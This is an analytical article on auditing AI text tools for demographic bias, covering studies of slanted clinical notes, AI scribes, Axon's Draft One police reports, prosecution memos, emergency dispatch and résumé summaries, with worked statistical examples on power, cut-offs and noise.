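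The study measured how strongly each factor was related to the models' answers. For treatments, it used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. For attitudes, it used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores explained by a factor. On both measures, slanted wording had a far larger effect than name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The paper plots the effect sizes but does not discuss their values in the text.

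The comparison favours wording, because a note could contain 21 slanted passages but only one race. Suppose each slanted passage lowers a score by one point, and so does a demographic label. If half the notes have no slanted passages and half have 21, wording accounts for 441 (21²) times as much of the variation as the label does. A fairer test would compare one slanted passage with one change of label. The results are still a good reason to test slanted wording as well as labels, because a tool could pass every matched-pair test and remain very sensitive to slanted words such as "insists".

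### How to read a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of its cause. Here the horizontal axis is the number of slanted passages, and the vertical axis is the change in the treatment score from the neutral note. A steeper curve means a more sensitive model. Huang and colleagues calculated the correlation between dose and score, which measures how consistently the score changes with dose, so it can be almost perfect whether the score falls steadily by 2 points or by 50.

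To calculate a gap between groups from the curve, one also needs to know how much slant each group's notes contain. Suppose notes average 1.2 slanted passages for one group and 0.8 for another, and each passage lowers the score by 2 points. The first group loses 2.4 points and the second 1.6, so the difference in wording produces a 0.8-point gap in care. The model responds to both groups in the same way and passes on the bias in the notes.

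Now suppose that the same passage lowers the first group's score by 3 points and the second group's by 2. The losses are 3.6 and 1.6 points, a gap of 2.0 points. The notes account for 0.8 points of the gap, and the model's stronger reaction to slant about the first group accounts for the other 1.2. The auditor can detect this difference in reaction only by drawing a separate curve for each group and comparing the slopes.

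*Artificial Intolerance* gave every demographic variant the same slanted passages, so the slant in its inputs didn't differ between groups. It shows that the models are sensitive to slant, but doesn't report whether the effect differed by race or gender. The team has published the raw outputs, so other researchers could check this for three of the four conditions. They would also need to compare the scores on the neutral note, because if a model already gives one group the lowest possible score there, slanted wording can't lower it further, and the flat curve would look like fair treatment.

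### More reasoning and rewritten notes

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model most affected for each condition. The first was to set its reasoning effort, the amount of working it does before answering, to high or maximum. This reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of slanted passages rose. With the most heavily slanted notes about cirrhosis, it made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash.

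The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinical fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude ratings much.

The paper concludes that the models struggle to recognise slanted language even though it influences them. Missing information could also explain the result. A model can turn "no-showed" into "did not attend", but it can't restore an explanation that the slanted note leaves out, and it was instructed not to add one. Even a perfect rewrite would therefore differ from the neutral note. Comparing the rewritten notes with the slanted ones, phrase by phrase, would show how much slanted language the models had missed.

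### AI drafts and what clinicians change

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, stigmatising terms were slightly more common in clinicians' final notes than in the AI scribes' drafts. Clinicians added such terms to 5,453 of the 66,297 sections and removed them from 3,307.

They were more likely to clear a section of such terms than to introduce them. Editing removed every term from 17% of the sections whose drafts contained any, and added a term to 8% of those whose drafts contained none. The total rose because far more drafts had no terms to begin with.

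The word list, with its many neutral uses of "control", is a weak point. "Control" and "believes" made up 52% of all the mentions in the drafts, and "believes" appears even in the neutral notes that Huang and colleagues used. The published counts allow a partial check:

| Terms counted | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final notes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 | 16% |
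| Without "control" and "believes" | 9,502 | 13,461 | 42% |
| Also without "states" and "apparently" | about 9,100 | 10,639 | 16–17% |
| Also without "declined" and "declines" | about 7,700 | 8,553 | 10–11% |

The increase is much larger without "control" and "believes". Most of the difference comes from "states" and "apparently", which clinicians added a combined 2,029 times. "Apparently" is the clearer sign of doubt. Mentions rise in every row, so the finding that editing adds such terms doesn't depend on those six words, but the size of the increase does.

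Some of the additions are harder to dispute. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "unreliable", "adamant" and "poor historian". The study may have undercounted removals because it excluded 32,034 pairs in which the final section was empty. Clinicians may have deleted some of those drafts because of how the drafts described the patient.

The results don't show where the terms in the drafts came from. The scribe may have repeated a patient's own words, such as "I'm unsure when it started" or "I failed the last two diets". It may also have turned "I couldn't get to the pharmacy" into "failed to collect her prescription". Without the recording, an auditor can't tell which happened. The study also has no breakdown by patient group or vendor, so the increase could have been equal for everyone or much larger for some.

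### Errors in software that scores the notes

An auditor might use a language model to recognise slant from context instead of relying on a word list. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small Llama models on 3,643 human-labelled clinical notes. The best combination of model and settings classified 70.2% of the notes correctly. It caught 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but also flagged 52.6% of the others. With no examples in its instructions, the smaller model caught as few as 2% of the stigmatising notes.

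Errors like these shrink the gap that an auditor sees. If a scorer catches a share $t$ of the slanted notes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(t-f)\times\text{true gap}$$

provided that $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups. For the best Llama result, $t-f$ is 0.415, so a true gap of 10 points would look like one of about 4. The false alarms would also swamp anything rare. In 1,000 notes of which 10 were slanted, the model would flag 9 of those 10 and about 520 of the others. Larger and newer models may do much better, but an auditor needs to know both error rates before trusting the result.

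The scorer's error rates may also differ between the texts in an audit. Xavier and colleagues found that false alarms were most common in long notes full of clinical detail, where the models sometimes flagged neutral phrases such as "controlled diabetes". Because a summary is shorter than its source, the scorer might flag it less often, which would make the tool appear to have removed slant that was never there. The scorer could also create a false gap between groups if one group of patients is sicker and has longer notes. Blind human checks should therefore cover each kind of text as well as each group.

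### Comparing source, draft and final note

To find out whether a scribe or summariser enlarges the gap, an auditor needs three texts for each patient: the source, which is a recording or an existing note, the AI draft and the final version. The auditor scores all three on the same measure and compares the groups at each point. Suppose these are the shares of texts that cast doubt on the patient's account:

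| Text | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source notes | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| AI drafts | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| Final notes | 13% | 8% | 5 points |

The tool dropped a quarter of the expressions of doubt for each group, which narrowed the gap between them by 1 point. Editing then widened the gap by 2 points. Comparing only the source and final notes would show just the net increase of 1 point.

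Following each doubting phrase through the three texts gives more detail than the totals:

| In the source? | In the draft? | In the final note? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The tool passed it on and the clinician kept it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The tool passed it on and the clinician removed it |
| Yes | No | No | The tool removed it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The tool removed it and the clinician put it back |
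| No | Yes | Yes | The tool added it and the clinician kept it |
| No | Yes | No | The tool added it and the clinician removed it |
| No | No | Yes | The clinician added it |

Zhou and colleagues had only the drafts and final notes, so they could not distinguish the first row from the fifth.

When the source is a conversation, a reviewer has to judge what the draft's words imply as well as check whether they match the transcript. A patient may say, "I do take them, honestly," and the draft may read, "She insists that she takes her medication." The word "insists" is not in the transcript and implies doubt, so the reviewer has to decide whether anything in the conversation supports that doubt. A clinician may also add a justified doubt based on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a blood test.

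Doubting phrases are rare, so an auditor sampling notes at random would need roughly 10,000 about each group just to detect the gap that Beach and colleagues found. It is more efficient to start with notes that contain such a phrase and measure how often the tool keeps it for each group. That sample can't show how often the tool adds doubt where there was none, so the auditor also needs a sample of notes without such phrases.

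*Beyond Time Saved* also recommends comparing a scribe's notes with those clinicians wrote by hand before they had the tool. A scribe could add some slant and still leave records less slanted than they used to be. The article examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use, and none broke down results by patients' language or demographic group.

No published study appears to have compared source, draft and final note by patient group. Zhou and colleagues call for researchers to trace stigmatising terms from the recording to the final note and, separately, to report results by patient group. Hospitals that keep the drafts could already do part of this without recordings. They usually have each patient's race, sex and insurance on file, so they could check whether clinicians' edits add stigmatising terms more often for some groups. With 5,000 draft sections free of such terms for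 one group and 40,000 for another, they could expect to detect a difference of about 1.1 percentage points in how often clinicians add one. If a few clinicians make most of the additions, the difference would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.

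## Judging a vendor's evidence: AI-written police reports

A hospital that keeps its AI drafts can check them for bias, but defendants and the public can rarely check AI-written police reports, so they depend heavily on what the vendor publishes. The best-known product for writing these reports is Draft One, from Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras. In 2024 Axon announced that it had tested Draft One for racial bias and found no significant differences.

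### From body-camera audio to a signed report

*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how Draft One works. The officer selects a body-camera recording, and the software transcribes the audio. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 when the paper was written) turns the transcript into a first-person narrative from the officer's point of view. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and swears that it is true.

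The model works from the transcript alone, so the draft leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. It may also include things unrelated to the incident. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* recounts a case in Utah where a film was playing in the background and the AI reported that the officer had turned into a frog.

Axon's default settings for Draft One exclude felonies and arrests, but Stanley quotes its executives as saying that most agencies then using the product used it for all incidents. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan. The main attraction is speed. Axon claims on its website that the product halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’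 reports* (2026), but an early randomised trial in one department found no time saved.

### Axon's two racial bias studies

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), a post on its own site, summarises both studies. Each used 382 sample reports and three measures: consistency (whether the narrative agreed with the transcript), completeness (whether it contained all the relevant facts) and severity of wording (the number of incriminating words about the suspect, such as "fled" instead of "left").

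In the first study, Axon changed one word in each transcript, the suspect's race, as in "The person who stole my purse was a Black male". The word could be Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, or a neutral term as a control. In the second study, Axon used reports whose transcripts didn't mention race. It took the race from the form attached to each report and compared the narratives for different groups, in case the location or the speakers' choice of words had influenced the tool. Neither study found a statistically significant difference on any measure.

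The first study is a proper matched-pair test, and its control is a strength because it can separate the effect of a particular race from the effect of mentioning race at all. But the post gives no error rates, differences or confidence intervals. It says more detailed reports will follow.

### What 382 reports could detect

Without those figures, a reader can still work out roughly how large a difference the studies would have been likely to find. Suppose the tool leaves out a relevant fact in 10% of reports about White suspects. (This rate is an assumption.) If an analyst treats the two groups of reports as unrelated, the smallest difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is

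$$D=2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of reports in each group. With 382 reports per group, $D$ is about 7 points, so the rate for Black suspects would have to reach 17%. If the true rate were 15%, the study would miss the difference 45% of the time.

A paired analysis can detect smaller differences. If changing the race altered whether the fact was missing in 8% of pairs, it could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. Axon doesn't say which analysis it used.

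In the second study, 382 appears to be the total for all races, which makes it much weaker:

| Reports compared | Smallest detectable rise from 10% |
|---|---|
| 382 matched pairs, 8% of which disagree | 4 points |
| 382 in each group, ignoring the pairing | 7 points |
| 191 in each group | 10 points |
| 200 about one group and 60 about another | 17 points |

Each of these figures is for a single comparison. Comparing four races with the control on three measures takes 12 tests, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the 7 points to about 9.

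Some doubt would remain even if the tool had left out a fact in exactly 10% of reports for both groups, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, ignoring the pairing, would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Axon could make its result far more useful by publishing such an interval for each measure, without revealing anything about how the product works.

### What the tests did not vary

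The first study changed the race in the transcript, after speech recognition had already made any errors, so it can't show whether Draft One works as well for speakers of African American English as for other people. The second study may have included such speakers, but Axon compared the narratives with the transcripts, not the recordings. If the software misheard a suspect and the draft repeated the mistake, Axon would still count the draft as consistent.

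Audio quality matters for the same reason. Stanley cites customers who said the product performed worse in loud places, during long interviews and when radio chatter interrupted. If officers record one group more often on noisy streets and another more often in quiet homes, reports about the first group will contain more errors, even if everyone speaks the same way.

The first study also kept the officer's words the same. An officer might say "he's getting aggressive" about one man and "he's upset" about another, and the tool's drafts may preserve, soften or sharpen that contrast. Testing this would require transcripts that differ only in the officer's wording, like the slanted clinical notes used by Huang and colleagues.

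It is unclear whether people or software scored the narratives, and whether the scorers knew the suspect's race. The completeness measure is also limited because it treats all relevant facts alike. An auditor should count facts that help the suspect ("he said the bag was his") separately from facts that harm them ("he ran when he saw me"), as with needs and supports in a care summary.

Axon says it prevents embellishment by turning off the model's "creativity". If this means setting the temperature close to 0, it should reduce random additions. But the model would then almost always pick the most likely word, so when words such as "fled" and "left" are nearly tied, a tiny effect of race could decide which one it writes.

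### Why comparing different incidents cannot isolate the tool

The second study compared reports about different events. Suppose that, among reports about Black suspects, the tool omits a relevant fact from 8% of short ones and 16% of long ones. For White suspects, the rates are 6% and 14%. If 25% of the reports about Black suspects and 50% of those about White suspects are long, the overall rate is 10% for both groups, even though the tool does worse for Black suspects among both short and long reports.

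A difference in the totals would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from the length or type of the incidents, the officers involved or the tool. Severity of wording is the measure most affected by what happened in the incident, since "fled" is the right word if the suspect fled. Axon could have isolated the tool's effect by comparing incidents of the same type and length, or by subtracting the severity of each transcript from that of its report.

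### A null result read as equality

In a third study from the same post, 24 experts rated 120 reports without knowing whether officers had drafted them alone or with Draft One. The Draft One reports scored significantly better on terminology and coherence. The differences in completeness, neutrality and objectivity weren't significant. Axon acknowledges that the sample was too small to confirm an improvement on those three, yet concludes that Draft One performs as well as officers. The data don't support that conclusion, because with 60 reports of each kind, a comparison of average scores would usually detect only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

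Reports written with Draft One also contained fewer "very active" words about suspects, such as "run". Axon suggests that this may better protect the presumption of innocence. It might, but a report is inaccurate if it says a suspect walked when he ran.

None of the five ratings was for accuracy. A later independent study, described in a post by the ACLU of Oregon, covered accuracy. Ninety-two senior officers reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and could not tell which were which. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The gap equaled a drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile. A study the size of Axon's would fail to detect a gap that large about half the time.

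Critics' evidence needs the same scrutiny as Axon's. The p-value for accuracy was 0.038, but accuracy was one of five qualities the reviewers rated. Unless the team had chosen it as the main measure in advance, the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The ratings also measure only how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers. Neither of these quality studies compared suspects by race.

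### More than 140,000 prosecution memos

The next person to use a police report is often a prosecutor. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in a Columbia University law journal, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo showed racial bias when it wrote memos on whether to charge someone. They took 20 real reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences and varied the name of the person arrested, using 15 names typical of Black men and 15 typical of White men. They also stated the person's race. For each report, they wrote a second version with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search or evidence that ruled out the crime.

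The model received every version 30 times with each of four instructions. Two instructions came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, with one short and one detailed in each pair. Besides writing the memo, the model scored how strongly it favoured charges. The team analysed these scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as the dividing line.

White men scored 0.45 points higher than Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 1.0, so the experiment rules out all but very small average differences on these 20 reports. This null result is much more informative than Axon's because the paper publishes the estimate, its uncertainty and a calculation of what the experiment could detect.

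The average score was above 50 for nearly every report, whatever the person's race. With the detailed defence instruction, a minor or moderate flaw lowered the score by only 4 to 6 points, while a severe one lowered it by 35. One memo predicted drug possession charges but also stated that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. Another cited a shoplifter's failure to pay, although the report mentioned "paying for the items".

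Pulvino and colleagues call this a default toward prosecution. The defence results support that claim less than they appear to, because those instructions asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score could be a realistic forecast. To establish how strongly the model favours prosecution, researchers would also need prosecutors' own decisions on the same reports. The model's failure to react to moderate flaws is more convincing evidence, since it doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

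The model recommended charges almost every time, and this default may also have masked racial bias. Pulvino and colleagues warn that newer models may have a weaker default but respond more to subtle signs of race, so an auditor shouldn't assume the null result still holds.

### How the same default can fall unequally

A tool that treats every matched pair identically can still do more harm to one group if the cases it receives are different. Suppose the police arrest 100 people from each of two groups, and group A's cases more often have a serious legal flaw because officers stop its members on thinner grounds:

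| Per 100 arrests | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a serious flaw | 30 | 15 |
| Charged by a careful prosecutor | 70 | 85 |
| Charged if the tool always recommends it | 100 | 100 |
| Charged despite a serious flaw | 30 | 15 |

The tool removes the 15-point gap in charging rates, but it prevents twice as many dismissals per arrest in group A as in the other group. An auditor who compared only charging rates would miss this and think the tool had made the system more equal. If the police also arrest members of group A at twice the rate, then group A has four times as many people wrongly charged, relative to its population. Swapping the race in every file would not reveal these disparities.

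Draft One could have its own default, such as leaving out a suspect's objection to a search. An auditor could test for this by adding a clear legal problem to some transcripts, such as an officer opening a car boot after the driver has refused permission, and counting how many drafts mention the refusal. This test needs no demographic labels. The auditor could then estimate which groups the omission affects most, using records of whom the police search and how often those searches find nothing.

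### Small effects in both directions: emergency calls

An average can also hide opposite effects. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assign calls to one of five priority levels. It used 15 pairs of invented calls in English and Mandarin and collected 19,800 answers.

In five of the pairs, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. In English, the description raised the priority of a call about a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar by an average of 0.116 levels, but lowered the priority of a call about a man who had followed the caller home by 0.220 levels. The other three calls showed no significant effect, and the average over all five was about −0.03. If Axon's 382 transcripts included incidents of both kinds, a comparison of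 totals could also have missed opposing effects like these.

Nearly all the bias appeared in ambiguous calls. For violence in progress, the average change was 0.015 levels in either direction, compared with 0.207 when the urgency was less clear. Race had the smallest effects overall, and signs of being Muslim had the largest. Those signs raised the priority of an abandoned bag in the subway but lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument.

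The control here is less informative than Axon's. No version described the suspect as White, so the effect might come from giving any description of him. The 30 runs per call differed only in short opening and closing phrases, so they are weak evidence of how other calls would turn out. It is also unclear whom a lower priority favours, since it may spare the suspect an encounter with the police but leave the caller waiting longer for help.

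A test of AI-written police reports should include ambiguous incidents, such as a scuffle where it is unclear who started it, and report results separately for ambiguous and clear incidents.

### Objections and Axon's replies

Stanley argues that the police should not use such tools at all. The software can mishear dialect and carry the error into a report, and reading a draft can alter the officer's memory before they have given their own account. The public also can't see Axon's instructions to the model, so Axon could in principle instruct it not to portray an officer as breaking the law without the public knowing. Stanley suggests that officers instead dictate what happened and let software transcribe it. The recording would preserve the officer's own account, and an auditor could check the report against the recording.

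A second concern is that Axon has a commercial interest in what goes into police reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a vendor could train its AI to leave out its other products or show them in a good light. This is an argument about incentives, and a matched pair of transcripts could test it. If the two differed only in whether the officer used Axon's stun gun or a competitor's, the drafts should describe the weapon's use in the same way.

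Axon's main reply is that the officer checks the draft and has the final say, but how well this works depends on how many mistakes officers catch. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports containing planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text and were not at work, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a separate test, an AI wrote that an assault victim had refused to go to hospital, when the source said only that nobody had taken the victim there. An error like this can make someone seem uncooperative, and it is easy to overlook because it sounds plausible.

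Departments can set Draft One to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the drafts. Axon's chief executive has conceded that most agencies don't want the feature. Absurd sentences are also much easier to spot than a realistic error, such as a wrongly reported refusal.

In 2026, reporters obtained emails in which police in Lafayette, Indiana, complained that Axon's Form One, a tool that fills in forms, had recorded names and number plates wrongly. Axon replied that the department had early access to an unfinished tool, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). The complaints are weak evidence about Draft One, which is a different Axon product.

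Published tests are also scarce in Britain. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that under national guidance, forces should check AI tools for racial disparities, but the guidance gives little detail on how, and forces rarely carry out such checks or publish them. At the researchers' workshop for police, community representatives and academics, three groups rated AI summaries of police reports. Two rated them medium risk, to be used only with rigorous checks, and the third rated them low risk.

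### What the law requires agencies to keep

An outsider needs the original draft to find out what the tool wrote and what the officer changed. Stanley recounts that an Axon executive told prosecutors the company deliberately did not store the draft, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from public records that Draft One seemed designed to avoid audits (*Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency*, republished by Techdirt, 2025).

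Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 (*Penal Code section 13663*) has required police agencies to keep the first draft of any report written fully or partly by AI for as long as they keep the report itself. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. Each report must name the program and carry a prominent notice that AI was used, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. EFF supported the bill because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote.

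Utah's law is older and weaker. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer and a statement that the author has checked the report for accuracy, but does not mention drafts. A follow-up bill passed the state Senate 28 to 0 in February 2026 but failed to pass the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), written for police leaders, describes the different approaches other states have taken to police AI.

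| Requirement | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Officer confirms accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the first draft | Yes | No |
| Record which footage the AI used | Yes | No |
| Keep a log of every edit | No | No |

An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 524 would have required a record of every change and the name of whoever made it. Under the final law, an auditor can compare the draft with the final report but can't tell whether the officer or a supervisor made a particular change. The law also seems to cover only tools that work from recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply when an officer types notes into a general chatbot.

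Even so, California agencies now hold the recording, the draft and the final report for each incident, the same three stages that an auditor needs for clinical notes. They could measure whether drafts omit more of what Black suspects say in their own defence, and whether officers' edits add more severe words about them. The law doesn't require agencies to publish the drafts, so researchers would need their cooperation or a successful records request. The law also doesn't mention the transcript. If an agency hasn't kept it, an auditor who finds a misquotation will have to transcribe the footage again to look for the cause, and the software used the second time may not make the same mistake.

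## From the text to the decision: résumé summaries, readers and repeated use

Comparing a recording, a draft and a final report can show that the text differs between groups, but not whether the difference affects anyone. That depends on who reads the text and how they decide. Many decisions involve a cut-off, such as when an employer interviews only the highest-scoring applicants or a council funds care only above a certain level of need.

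### How a cut-off changes a small difference

Suppose an employer scores applicants from two groups on the basis of AI summaries. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group A's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than group B's. The effect of this difference depends on where the employer sets the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap in points | A's rate divided by B's |
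|---|---|---|---|---|
| At group B's average | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 18.4% | 15.9% | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6 | 1.26 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 0.19% | 0.13% | 0.05 | 1.38 |

Raising the cut-off widens the ratio between the two groups' pass rates but narrows the gap in percentage points, so an auditor should report both. At the lowest cut-off, group B's pass rate is 93% of group A's, which is acceptable under the 80% rule from US employment policy. At two standard deviations, it falls to 79%, just below the threshold. The same summaries could therefore pass an audit at a firm that interviews half its applicants and fail at a firm that interviews one in forty.

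A cut-off can also produce a gap between groups that have the same average score. If group A's scores are spread 10% more widely than group B's, and the cut-off is two of group B's standard deviations above the average, 3.5% of group A and 2.3% of group B will pass. An auditor who compares only average scores will miss this difference.

### Nearly a million résumé summaries

Nghiem and colleagues looked for both kinds of difference in summaries of job applications. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles, using career histories based on anonymised real résumés and task descriptions from the US Department of Labor. They matched the résumés with real job adverts and made eight versions of each résumé, with a different name for each combination of male or female and White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. GPT-4o-mini and three open models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), all from 2024, summarised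 every version twice for each of three adverts, producing 982,656 summaries.

Each summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The instructions were to leave out the name and use neutral pronouns, and the models nearly always did.

On average, the summaries differed little between groups of names. The largest difference in length between any two groups was 0.71 tokens, in summaries that were typically about 100 tokens long. Sentiment differed by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the mix of tasks mentioned differed by less than 2 percentage points. Unsupported content was also rare. A member of Nghiem and colleagues' team checked 50 sentences that software had flagged as poorly supported by the résumé, and judged 40 to be accurate paraphrases and only 3 to be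 real inventions.

The larger changes were in the fourth, evaluative sentence. The team scored it from 0 to 1 for agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who leads and takes initiative. To allow for the noise floor, they set a threshold for score changes that only 5% of reruns with the same name exceeded, then counted how often changing the name exceeded it. For the most affected pair of groups, this happened in 9.6% of swaps with Gemma, 8.8% with Llama, 7.5% with Qwen and 5.3% with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini rate was close to the 5% expected from rerunning the same name.

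These large changes had little consistent direction. When Gemma's summaries of an Asian man and a White woman differed a lot, the man's summary scored higher on agency about as often as the woman's.

The agency scores may also exaggerate how different the sentences would seem to a recruiter. In one pair, Llama summarised the same résumé for a chief executive's job. Under an Asian woman's name, it mentioned "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" and communicate with stakeholders, which scored 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which scored 0.90. Few recruiters would see the two as near opposites, although the second suggests someone who has done these things rather than someone who could.

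It is hard to say how much of the excess over the noise floor is due to race or gender. The team used a temperature of 0, at which a rerun often gives the same text, and Gemma's evaluative sentence had exactly the same agency score in 77% of reruns. Even a meaningless change to the input might alter the text more often than a rerun does. Swapping two names from the same group would test this, but each résumé had only one name per group.

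Nghiem and colleagues found that swaps between races caused extreme changes more often than swaps within a race. They argue that the demographic contrast between the names caused this difference. However, the man's and woman's names within each race shared a surname, so swaps within a race also changed less of the text.

### A simulated hiring decision

To see whether the differences would affect hiring, Nghiem and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers. Each rated applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10 after reading the original résumé, the full summary or only the summary's evaluative sentence. The team used 5,000 sets of eight versions for each condition.

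Eight versions make 28 pairs. If $k$ of them reach the cut-off, the flip rate is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

Suppose the cut-off is 6 and a résumé reaches it under six of its eight names. Then 12 of the 28 pairs (6 × 2) disagree, a flip rate of 43%. If all eight versions pass or all eight fail, the rate is 0. The highest possible rate is 57%, when four pass and four fail.

These are the results for summaries that Gemma wrote. The third column gives the average difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores:

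| Judge | Text it read | Highest minus lowest score | Sets differing by 2 points or more | Flip rate at a cut-off of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

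The judges consistently gave some groups' résumés higher scores. GPT-4o-mini's average score was highest for Black and Hispanic women, at 5.66, and lowest for White men, at 5.50. In well-known field experiments, by contrast, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often. Judging from the published effect size, the difference in scores is about a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the example of groups A and B. If a very selective employer relied on these scores, the ratio between the groups' selection rates could be noticeable.

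That preference almost disappeared when GPT-4o-mini read full summaries, where the group averages differed by only 0.02 points. This is probably because the summaries left out the name, so the model was reading a nearly anonymous application. By this measure, the summaries made the process fairer.

The evaluative sentence alone gave less stable results. With Gemma as judge, its flip rate was 10.2%, compared with 2.9% for résumés. The flip rate depends partly on where the cut-off falls. In GPT-4o-mini's scoring, evaluative sentences averaged 6.3 and full summaries about 7.0, so more of the evaluative sentences' scores were close to the cut-off of 6. But the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also larger for evaluative sentences.

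Scores for the evaluative sentences showed no clear direction. For sentences by GPT-4o-mini, none of six tests found a significant difference between groups. For sentences by Gemma, five of six did, but the differences were tiny. (These tests ignored the matching between versions, so they could have missed small differences.)

Full summaries were about as stable as résumés on average, but less stable when the evaluative sentence varied a lot. Nghiem and colleagues looked at the 10% of Gemma's sets with the most variation in agency score. In 15.2% of these, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the full summaries differed by 2 points or more, compared with 7.2% for the corresponding résumés. The team concludes that the evaluative sentence influences how the judge reads the facts. But the factual sentences may also have varied more in those sets. A better test would keep the three factual sentences the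 same and change only the evaluative one.

### Bias, arbitrariness or noise?

A difference between two summaries can reflect bias, arbitrariness or noise. Bias, in the usual sense, is a consistent advantage for one group. If names change outcomes in no consistent direction, the process is arbitrary, and a particular applicant might lose an interview because of her name even though her group as a whole loses nothing. If the summary would have changed just as much on a second run with the same name, the difference is noise.

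The most useful evidence comes from comparing name changes with reruns on the same résumé and job. About 20% of all sets had an extreme change in wording on a rerun with the same name. Among the sets in which some name swap caused an extreme change, 72% to 88% also had one on a rerun, across the four models and two measures of wording. The published rates also imply that nearly every set that was unstable on a rerun was unstable when the name changed.

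So most of the extreme changes happened with applications that were already unstable. This would be expected if two wordings were nearly tied, because a tiny difference in how the computer carries out the calculation could then change the choice as easily as a different name could. Applications tended to be less stable if they listed more past jobs and more stable if they matched the advert well. Instability is therefore likely to affect borderline applicants most, who are also the ones for whom a small change in score matters.

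In the other 12% to 28%, the name alone could have made the difference. But each name had only two runs, and an unstable application can give the same result twice by chance. The name can also have a real effect on an unstable application. Separating these possibilities would take many more runs of each name.

Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness by comparing the probabilities of each outcome, so a single pair of different summaries doesn't violate it if both names have the same chance of getting the better one. Nghiem and colleagues describe the changes as a violation, but the flip rates can't show whether that is right, because the team compared them with the rates for résumés, not with how often the decision changed when the same name was run twice.

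The variation appears to be mostly noise, though the open models show some name effects that may or may not be demographic. The instability can still harm applicants. An employer who runs the tool once sees only one version of the evaluative sentence, and the applicant never learns if another run would have been more favorable. If many employers use the same model with the same settings, the same person may get the worse version every time. Nghiem and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who argue that arbitrary exclusion on this scale is harmful even when it falls on no particular group.

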